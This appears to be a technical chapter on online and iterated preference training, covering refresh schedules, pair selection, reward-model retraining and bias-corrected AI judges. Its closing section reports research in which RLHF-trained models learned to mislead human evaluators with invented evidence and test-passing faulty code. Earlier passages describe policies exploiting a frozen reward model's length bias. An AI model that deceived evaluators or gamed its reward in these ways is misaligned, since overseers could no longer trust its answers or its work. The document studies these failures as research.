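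The right interval depends on how far the policy moves between refreshes, so a number of steps that works in one setting may not work in another. The chat experiments went through all of their only 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, so a refresh every 100 steps would have meant about three passes with the same sampler. Longer intervals make training faster because the sampler can answer all the prompts up to the next refresh in parallel while training continues on other machines.

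The experiments also complicate the earlier theoretical warning about resetting the reference model. In the maths runs, keeping DPO's reference fixed made responses more likely to suddenly become very short, and validation reward fell along with their length. Updating the reference along with the sampler reduced that risk. Entropy still fell substantially in every maths run with a refreshed sampler, and adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably stabilise it.

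Human judges can't keep up with any of these schedules. Guo and colleagues found that a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000 and cites 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. A pipeline with an automated judge can therefore refresh its data thousands of times, compared with perhaps a dozen for one that depends on people.

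### What to keep, and whose responses to compare

The simplest loop discards each batch after use. This is wasteful because old judgements usually remain correct, and the stability results in the last section give another reason to keep some older responses. There is also some evidence that a mixture produces better models. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal et al., 2024) compared training on a model's own responses, on other models' responses, and on both. The mixture gave the best results for both models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, it included five responses from the model about to be trained and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which could contain things the model would rarely write itself.

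Freshness may matter more for the losing response in a pair than for the winning one. Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to pairs whose losing response resembled the policy's current output, and this alone got nearly all the benefit of weighting by both responses. Weighting by the winning response alone usually did worse than ordinary DPO. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a mistake only helps if the policy still makes it, while a good response is worth imitating whatever its source. The self-rewarding experiment in the last section did better with older losing responses, but only after the model's own winning and losing responses had become too similar to learn from.

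The two responses can also come from different policies. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how a poor choice of policies can make nearly every comparison uninformative. Suppose two good stories have true rewards of 10 and 8, and a bad one has a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the good stories beat the bad one 99.995% and 99.97% of the time. If one side of every pair comes from a fixed reference model that mostly writes the bad story, finding out which good story is better would take many thousands of comparisons. Comparing the two good stories directly would take far fewer, because the better one wins 88% of the time.

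Taking both responses from the current policy can also fail if the algorithm gives a bonus to responses whose quality relative to a baseline is uncertain, as some do. If the baseline story is absent from the early data, the policy keeps writing two other stories because their advantage over it is uncertain, but these are compared only with each other. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the KL coefficient. They propose taking one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, so that the baseline improves along with the policy. Their guarantee covers a finite set of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than open-ended text.

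### Choosing pairs by margin

The most common rule is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Suppose again that each score is a story's true quality plus an independent error that varies as much as the quality does. A label on a random pair is then right 75% of the time. If the pair is instead the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 stories, the label is right about 99% of the time, because a large gap in scores is rarely due to error alone.

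However, the rule also disproportionately selects responses that the evaluator badly overrates. The earlier trick, for example, appears in one story in 1,000 and always gets the top score. A random pair includes such a story 0.2% of the time, but the top-scoring story out of 16 has the trick 1.6% of the time. Selecting by margin therefore makes the policy learn the trick from eight times as many pairs. It also produces mostly pairs that are easy to tell apart, so the policy sees few comparisons between a good story and a slightly better one.

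Margin selection is expensive if every score costs money, because it needs $N$ judgements to produce one pair. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) starts from the same pool of up to 128 responses, but uses their text to select a few that are varied and representative, and labels only those.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Another approach is to request the judgement that would most improve the reward model. One way to find it is to train several reward models, or one model with several output layers, and look for pairs on which their predictions disagree. If half predict that story A has a 10% chance of beating story B and half predict 90%, the variance of their predictions is 0.16, and a judgement will show which half is wrong. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero. The outcome is just as hard to predict, but the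 models agree that the stories are about equally good, so another judgement would add little information.

This rule favours unusual responses, since reward models tend to disagree about text unlike their training data. Much of that text may be strange but not useful. More seriously, the rule overlooks errors that all the models share. If they all confidently overrate stories with citations, they agree on those pairs, and the judge may never see them. If a person judged the selected pairs, margin selection would at least present the overrated stories for correction, but it would only reinforce the error if the reward model's own ranking served as the label.

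### Choosing pairs, or candidates, for diversity

Many of the researchers who varied the refresh interval also developed a method, DivPO, to counter the loss of variety. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the rarest of the good responses as the winner and the most typical of the bad ones as the loser. A threshold $\rho$ determines which responses count as good or bad. If the bear stories score between 2 and 10 and $\rho=25\%$, any story scoring at least 8 can win and any scoring at most 4 can lose. An unusual story scoring 8.1 may then be chosen as the winner over a conventional one scoring 10. At $\rho=0$, the method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, as in ordinary selection.

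Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by using another language model as a judge. The team tested the first two measures by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random fictional people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, the model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The team measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes.

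| Training | Diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% |
| Offline DivPO, by word frequency | 45.0% |
| Online DivPO, by word frequency | 54.1% |

Ordinary DPO lost more variety online than offline, as the feedback loop in the last section would suggest, but DivPO gained more online. The average quality score from a reward model was nearly the same for the online versions of both methods. This test favours DivPO because any name is as good as any other, so more variety doesn't mean lower quality.

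The trade-off is clearer in the one-paragraph stories, where a threshold of 10% raised the number of distinct words across 16 stories from 708 under DPO to 737, with a very small loss in quality score. A threshold of 50% raised it to 921, but the score fell below that of the untrained model. DivPO is biased towards rare responses that only just pass, and these may include some that the evaluator wrongly let through. Counting distinct words can also overstate the gain in diversity by missing a narrowing of meaning like the one in the Olmo 3 models.

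Selection can't add variety that is missing from the pool. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting technique, tries to widen the pool by asking the model for several responses with their probabilities and drawing from that list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for collecting preference data and attributes much of the narrowing of responses to "typicality bias", the tendency of human judges to prefer familiar text. The technique exploits a gap between what models can describe and what they do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models had to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one.

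That gap is also the drawback for preference training, because the listed responses come from the policy under a different prompt, and the stated probabilities needn't match how often the policy would write each one in normal use. The data may be more varied, despite the disappointing "Once upon a time" results, but it is only loosely on-policy.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from March 2026, tests these ideas by measuring how few judgements a well-designed loop needs. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human feedback, stood in for the human judges. It scored two responses, converted the scores into a probability that the first would win, and picked the winner at random with that probability. Training used 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, with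 one judgement per prompt.

The team compared four procedures:

- **Offline RLHF** collects all the judgements on the original policy's responses, trains a reward model, and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** collects 400 batches at a time from the latest policy. It then retrains both models from their starting points, using all the judgements so far.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models a little after every batch.
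- **Information-directed exploration** adds an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to online RLHF and uses it to choose which pairs to judge.

In a round of online RLHF, the policy writes 16 responses to each of the 64 prompts. The judge compares two randomly chosen responses to each prompt, and the reward model takes one training step on the results. The policy then learns from the judged pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores under the updated reward model. It also writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, and the reward model alone ranks these. Each round produces 2,048 responses but uses 64 judgements. The method needs fewer labels but more computation, which is a sensible trade-off if people provide the labels.

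For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update is proportional to

$$\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins. A separate KL term pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent weights. The small positive number $\epsilon$ is what the paper calls an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance improved for a while and then collapsed, a pattern the team calls "tanking".

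The arithmetic suggests why the nudge works, though the paper doesn't explain it in detail. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If one response has a predicted 80% chance of beating the other, the two get signals of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, so the update pushes the first up as hard as it pushes the second down. Repeated pushes like this can move probability towards text that nobody has sampled, as can happen in offline DPO. With $\epsilon=0.05$, for example, the signals become $+0.35$ and $-0.25$, which leaves a slight net push towards responses the policy actually writes.

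To estimate uncertainty, the team attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which added less than 5% to its parameters. One network in each pair has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the judgements. Where data is plentiful, the trained networks learn to compensate for their random partners and the 100 predictions converge. Where data is scarce, the predictions continue to differ. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 responses, the algorithm sends the judge the one with the highest variance in predicted win probability. For example, when asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the model produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Comparing these two would have taught it almost nothing. The algorithm instead selected "positive" and "Neutral." for comparison.

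Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 judgements after fewer than 20,000 of its own. The ablations help to show where the gain came from:

- Updating the policy directly from the judgements, with no reward model, gave some improvement over offline RLHF but was not competitive with the full online method.
- Without the nudge, the team could avoid tanking by going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate, but both left the policy worse than the nudge did.
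- Giving the other procedures the larger output network used in information-directed exploration didn't improve them, so its extra capacity doesn't explain the result.

Online AI feedback worked well without a reward model, probably because it had 1.5 million judgements, enough for the policy to learn from each directly. With only 20,000 judged pairs, a reward model helps by generalising from them to thousands of unjudged ones.

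The paper's headline figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The paper fits each curve with $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ judgements, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The fits predict that a million judgements used online would match a billion used offline. No run used more than 200,000 judgements, so the prediction assumes that the offline curve still holds at 5,000 times that number. The prediction is also sensitive to the exponents, so the data constrain it only loosely. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 judgements to a thousandfold at a million, the online exponent must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold, which is still very large.

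The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated judge. The same Gemini-based model supplied the training labels and decided the final win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns that model's preferences. It can't show whether the policy came to exploit the judge's mistakes, because every exploit would count as an improvement. In the final test, the policy also chose its most likely token at every step, which hides any loss of variety. The simulated judge answers immediately, but collecting 20,000 judgements from people in batches of 64 would mean stopping about 312 times to wait for answers.

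### When a model's own responses help less

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that some models learn more from other models' responses than from their own. They gave each model two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of other models' responses, or from responses the model itself generated at the start of the round. The same reward model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives each round's gain in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points.

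| Model | Earlier training | Gain from existing responses | Gain from own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Existing responses | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own responses | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Existing responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Own responses | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | None | +0.2 | −1.6 |
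| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Existing responses | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Own responses | +1.5 | +1.3 |

In the first round, training on the model's own responses was three times as effective as training on existing ones for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% when trained on existing responses and then its own, but only 19.2% when trained on its own in both rounds. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B always did better with existing responses.

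Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A model that knows little about the preferences first needs varied examples, because its own samples seldom include a really good response. Once it can produce good responses, it benefits more from high-quality comparisons near its current output. To test this, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama-3, which was less varied than UltraFeedback but of higher quality. This dataset added 5.4 points when used in the first round and 8.6 points when used after a round on UltraFeedback. At that point, more training on UltraFeedback would have added only 3.0 points.

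However, responses close to the policy seem to have some value beyond their quality, which fits the coverage theory. After the round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, more than Llama-3's did, even though Zephyr's win rate was still lower than Llama-3's.

The proposed test for which stage a model has reached takes little compute. The developer has the preference model compare the policy's responses with those in the dataset, then trains on whichever source wins more often. Llama-3's responses won 62% of these comparisons before training, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The rule failed in one case: after training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from the existing data.

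These results are compatible with DeepMind's because the two teams mean different things by offline data. DeepMind's offline responses came from the model the policy started as, so newer responses were compared only with older ones from the same source. UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, some of them much stronger, such as GPT-4. A weak policy can learn more from a stronger model's old responses than from its own new ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that other models' responses worked slightly better for Mistral-7B, which Zephyr is built on, while the policy's own worked better for Llama-3. Sun and colleagues did not test frequent refreshing, since each round used a single set of samples.

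### Reweighting old responses instead

If new responses are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to the old ones that the current policy would be most likely to write. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues introduced, starts from a thought experiment. Imagine that the policy keeps writing pairs of responses, and that we keep a pair only if it already appears, with a label, in the old dataset. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities under the policy. So there is no need to do the sampling, and we can multiply each pair's DPO loss by that product:

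$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x,y_w)\;w(x,y_l)\;\log\sigma(m)\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the implicit rewards, as before, and WPO treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient. In principle, $w(x,y)$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, but the probability of a whole response is too small and variable to use, so WPO takes the geometric mean of its token probabilities. It also divides each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the policy, so that the policy's own text gets a weight near 1 even on prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

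Averaged over five runs on AlpacaEval 2.0, WPO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4%, and Llama-3's from 28.2% to 33.8%. Without the adjustment for prompts on which the model is unsure, Mistral-7B reached 22.0%. These are useful gains for a method that needs no new responses or judgements.

The geometric mean makes WPO a very mild correction. If two 300-token stories have average token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the policy is about $10^{90}$ times as likely to write the first, but the first story's weight before the adjustment is only twice as large. True weights would leave almost the entire dataset unused, so the compromise is reasonable, but it is far from simulating on-policy data. Ackermann and colleagues add that a proper correction would use the density ratio. WPO omits the ratio's denominator, so its weights would be right only if the model that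 wrote the data had been equally likely to write every response. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in their experiments.

Like any reweighting, WPO can't supply responses that the old dataset lacks. In the thought experiment, we discard any new pair that has no stored label. If no stored story has a moral, we discard every pair that could teach the policy about morals, and WPO only reweights the stories that remain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't close the gap with on-policy training. When they used the mixture of fresh and GPT-4 Turbo responses, even ordinary DPO raised Llama-3 to 44.2%, compared with the 33.8% that WPO reached on the old data. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote some of the responses, labelled all of them, and judged the benchmark.

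### Fresh responses and an outdated evaluator

Drawing new responses during training keeps the responses current, but the evaluator can still be out of date. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a second online DPO policy with a frozen reward model in place of PaLM 2-L. Both policies learned from their own latest responses, but the one trained with the frozen reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the other. The team thinks the main problem is that the reward model had learned from earlier responses, though it may also have been less accurate than PaLM 2-L from the start.

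A weak judge can cancel the benefit of fresh responses. When PaLM 2-XS judged the online policy's responses during training, the policy won 36% of automatic comparisons with offline DPO, which trained on older responses labeled by humans. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it won 82%. Human raters saw a smaller difference between the policy trained with PaLM 2-XS and offline DPO, scoring their quality at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5 on average.

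Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments used fresh responses from the policy but kept the reward model frozen, and the policy learned to exploit that model's bias towards long answers. The team reduced this problem by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. Online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 27.3% to 83.1%, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Some of that drop may be ordinary forgetting, since this run did not train on the maths dataset. But the chat reward model also did little to reward mathematical accuracy, and drawing newer samples could not correct that.

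More frequent sampling can even make an outdated evaluator more harmful. The straight-line reward model described earlier ranks the policy's new, longer stories backwards. While an offline pipeline would never use it to label those stories, an online pipeline does so at every step and trains the policy on the reversed rankings.

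## Retraining the evaluator on fresh judgements

Correct judgements of the policy's new, longer stories would teach the straight-line reward model to rank them properly. Collecting new judgements is the most direct way to keep an evaluator up to date, but it is expensive if people do the judging, and it relies on their judgements of the new responses being sound.

### Iterated RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of this loop, which Anthropic used on models with 52 billion parameters. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists 2020 work by Stiennon and colleagues as another early example, and describes the procedure as effective but expensive and slow.

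Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models predicted people's choices very well on ordinary pairs of helpful responses, but less accurately when both responses scored highly. This was partly because two very good responses are hard to tell apart, and partly because the training data contained few of them. In another test, the team trained a reward model on each half of the data, then trained policies against one of them. The reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policies gave higher scores than the other.

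Their remedy was to collect comparisons from the policies that reached those high scores:

1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to it and choose between two responses at each turn.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones.
4. Train a new reward model on the combined data.
5. Train a new policy against that reward model, and return to step 2.

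The team repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. It already had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from its original model and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 samples. Because RLHF tends to make responses less varied, the team showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different points in training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two policies, one using a reward model trained on the 44,000 original comparisons and the other using a reward model trained on the same number, split evenly between the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come from having more judgements. Some of it may have come from best-of-n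 sampling rather than the weekly loop, since best-of-n sampling supplied a third of the second dataset. Bai and colleagues also warn that their crowdworkers probably got better at the task over the project, which would have improved the later labels.

Retraining did not make the reward model fully reliable. The final version predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the original model's responses but only 67% on responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies also did not match the reward model's predictions.

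### What to keep from one round to the next

Bai and colleagues kept all their data and trained a new policy each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the alternatives in a small simulation, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges and also served as the gold evaluator.

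In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these judgements, starting from the same weights each time, and then used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds of each configuration, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

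| Choice | Options tested | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements for the new reward model | The latest round's; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all of them | All of them |
| Reward used in training | The latest reward model; the average or minimum score from all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy's starting point | The latest policy; a blend of its weights with those it started the round from; the supervised model | The supervised model |

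Keeping all the judgements had the clearest benefit, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this reward model was trained on 4,000 judgements, while the other two options had 1,000, so the advantage comes at least partly from the amount of data. The amount may matter more than usual here, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

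Fresh judgements helped even when the number of judgements stayed the same. After one round, the gold score collapsed and became negative at KL divergences above about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 judgements. This is good evidence that freshness itself helps, although it comes from the configuration with only four seeds.

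Combining reward models was less useful than keeping all the data. Suppose three old reward models each give the trick story a score of 10, and the newest gives it −1. Their average is 7.25, which still rewards the trick. The minimum is −1, which removes the incentive, but a good story also gets a low score if any one model underrates it. In the experiments with 70-million-parameter reward models, the average did no better than the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from keeping all the data.

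The policy's starting point mattered more. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. A better reward model helps little if the policy no longer produces the responses that model would score highly. Blending the weights led to steady improvement on average, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model discards what the policy has learned but keeps the judgements, which are usually the expensive part.

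The gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. The average proxy and gold scores had moved closer together, but the score distributions still diverged when the policy moved far from its starting point. A developer who tracks only the average gap could miss this divergence.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the simulated judge agrees perfectly with the gold evaluator because they are the same model. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cycle with real people, who asked agents to build towers and then rated the results. The researchers also added the new feedback to the old before retraining the reward model, but they ran only two rounds, on one task.

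### Why retraining may not settle

Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the responses it leads to gives back the same reward model. If $\pi_{[\theta]}$ is the policy trained against a reward model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss defined earlier, a stable reward model satisfies

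$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_{[\theta^*]}}(\theta)$$

The straight-line reward model shows how this can fail. When the stories average $m$ hundred words, with some 100 words longer and some 100 words shorter, the best-fitting line has a slope of $10-2m$. Suppose that each round starts from the latest policy, uses only the latest judgements, and lengthens the average story by $\eta$ hundred words for each point of slope:

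$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \eta\,(10 - 2m_k)$$

With $\eta=1$, the average goes from 300 words to 700, back to 300, and so on forever. Every judgement is correct and every reward model is the best possible fit to its data, but the policy keeps jumping over the ideal length of 500 words. With $\eta=0.5$, it reaches 500 words in one round and stays there, because the line is now flat. Smaller policy updates between rounds of judging can therefore make an oscillating loop settle.

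Keeping the old judgements also breaks the cycle, but only a more flexible reward model, such as one with a squared term, can make full use of them. If we combine the stories that average 300 words with those that average 700, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so training doesn't push the policy to change the length.

A general theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the responses change only slightly when the reward model does. Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails in RLHF, because a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the policy that PPO finds.

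### Updating the reward model at every step

Bai and colleagues needed about a week per update because people supplied the judgements. In mathematics, a program can check answers against known solutions, so the reward model can learn continuously. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this with policies of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Their reward model, VerifyRM, takes a problem, its reference answer and the policy's solution, and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.

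At each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and GRPO updates it using VerifyRM's scores. VerifyRM then trains on one new pair of solutions for each problem:

- **The winner** is a random solution from those 16 that Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, accepts as correct.
- **The loser** is the same solution after an assistant model has rewritten it to reach a wrong answer. Math-Verify has to reject the rewritten version.

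If there is no valid pair for a problem, VerifyRM skips it. It would be simpler to use the policy's solutions that Math-Verify rejects as the losing examples, but Math-Verify often rejects correct answers in an unusual format. On one benchmark, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but so were 204 of the 738 it rejected. Training on those rejections would have led VerifyRM to penalise many correct solutions.

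With VerifyRM frozen, the larger policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its average training reward jumped to nearly 1. The paper's results table lists 29.7% for that policy, presumably from later in training. When VerifyRM kept learning, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy reached 58.05%.

VerifyRM's accuracy on a fixed benchmark hardly changed during these updates, starting at 89.4% and then staying close to 89.7%. The frozen version that allowed the collapse and the updated version that prevented it would therefore have looked almost the same on a standard test.

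It isn't obvious why the updates worked. The solutions that the frozen VerifyRM overrated never appear as losers, because every loser is a rewritten correct solution. But the winner and loser are so alike in style that VerifyRM has to tell them apart by the answer, which may be enough to stop it overrating many such solutions. The paper's one ablation compares continuous scores with binary ones, so it doesn't show why the updates worked.

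The practical benefit was also small. Using Math-Verify directly as the reward gave an average accuracy of 57.5% across five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for Cooper. A developer who has reference answers and a good checker could avoid the collapse by leaving out the reward model. Cooper's approach would be more valuable where a program can confirm some good responses but can't score them all. Where no such program exists, some methods train the reward model on labels it produces itself, which carries different risks.

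### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

Many developers now have an AI judge label most of their data. They can still use people to find out how biased that judge is. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 stories and the judge compares each with a story from a baseline model, preferring the policy's story 70% of the time. People then audit a random 200 of these pairs. On those 200, the judge again prefers the policy's story 70% of the time, but people prefer it only 62% of the time. The judge is about 8 points too generous, so the corrected win rate is

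$$0.70 - (0.70 - 0.62) = 0.62$$

The estimate would be the same if the audit had happened to include easier pairs, on which the judge preferred the policy's story 73% of the time and people preferred it 65% of the time. The judge's verdicts on all 10,000 pairs can be used to correct for an unrepresentative audit sample.

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Say they differ on 20% of the audited pairs, or 40 of the 200. The judge must then have been too generous on 28 and too harsh on 12, since these give the net difference of 16 pairs, or 8 points. The standard error is

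$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 - 0.08^2}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.031$$

so the corrected win rate is 62%, give or take about 6 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the first term, so collecting more AI verdicts wouldn't help. The 200 human judgements alone would have given 62% with a margin of 6.7 points. All 10,000 verdicts from this judge were therefore worth only about 38 extra human judgements. If the judge disagreed with people on just 5% of pairs and was 3 points too generous, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and people alone would need nearly 900 judgements to match it.

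This correction gives the developer a better estimate but leaves the judge preferring the same stories as before. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the correction into the training objective, where it can change what the policy learns. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{AI-labelled}} \ell_i(\text{AI}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{audited}} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI}) - \ell_i(\text{human})\big]$$

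Here $\ell_i(\text{AI})$ is the DPO loss for pair $i$ using the judge's verdict, and $\ell_i(\text{human})$ is the loss using the person's. The bracket is zero where the two verdicts agree. Where they differ, the correction shifts the loss away from the judge's verdict and towards the person's. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the audited pairs are a random sample of the AI-labelled ones. If the audited pairs came from a different model, $w_i$ is the product of the density ratios for the two responses.

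Debiased IPO (DIPO) applies the same idea to a policy that keeps generating new responses. It uses the AI judge to estimate how often the current policy beats the reference model and subtracts a weighted estimate of the judge's bias.

Xia and colleagues prove that a limited human sample introduces an error of order $\sqrt{\nu/n}$ into DDPO, where $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement and $n$ is the number of audited pairs. In the example, this gives $\sqrt{0.20/200} \approx 0.032$, nearly the same as the standard error above.

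In most of their experiments, they flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the data. In the others, a less accurate language model supplied the AI labels and a better one played the role of the human annotators. The table gives win rates for policies sampled at a low temperature, which favors their most likely responses.

| Method and task | Source of AI labels | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | All labels correct |
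|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DDPO, dialogue | Weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| DIPO, summaries | Random flips | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO, summaries | Weaker model | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The correction helped every time, but random flips are an easy test. Flipping 40% of labels weakens an 80% preference to 56% without reversing it, whereas a real judge's bias towards long answers can reverse a preference. The gains were smaller with a weaker model as the judge, and for DIPO the gain was only 1.4 points. The experiments also don't include a policy trained on the audited fifth alone, which would be a useful comparison because the result in the worked example depended almost entirely on the human judgements.

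### Why the audit has to use current outputs

The judge's 8-point bias is an average over different kinds of story. Suppose the judge is 22 points too generous when the policy's story has a moral and 2 points too generous when it doesn't. If 30% of the policy's current stories have morals, the average bias is $0.3 \times 22 + 0.7 \times 2 = 8$ points.

Suppose the developer had audited only the original policy's stories, of which 0.1% had morals. It would have found a bias of about 2 points and corrected today's 70% to 68%, when the right answer is 62%. Auditing more of the old stories would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

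Density ratios can't reliably fix this, because there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 old stories includes none with morals to reweight. If one appears and the judge wrongly favours it, its weight of 300 adds $300/200$, or 150 percentage points, to the estimated bias. DIPO limits extreme weights to avoid such jumps, but this also prevents full correction in these cases. DIPO's guarantees assume that the true weights are within the limits. An audit of 200 current stories would include about 60 with morals and need no weights.

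DDPO avoids this problem if people audit a random part of the dataset it trains on. But that dataset is fixed, so the correction makes the old labels more accurate without adding any information about the policy's new responses.

### When the fresh judgements are wrong

The discussion so far has treated people's judgements as the standard, but Bai and colleagues had reason to doubt the judgements they collected. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers also often preferred responses with links that didn't work, even though their instructions said that "lying isn't helpful" and they could have checked the links by clicking on them.

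Training can make such errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate 7-billion-parameter models before and after PPO training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to test it. The last column below covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

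| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose substantially, but correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. On the programming task, their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% but failed the evaluators' first test.

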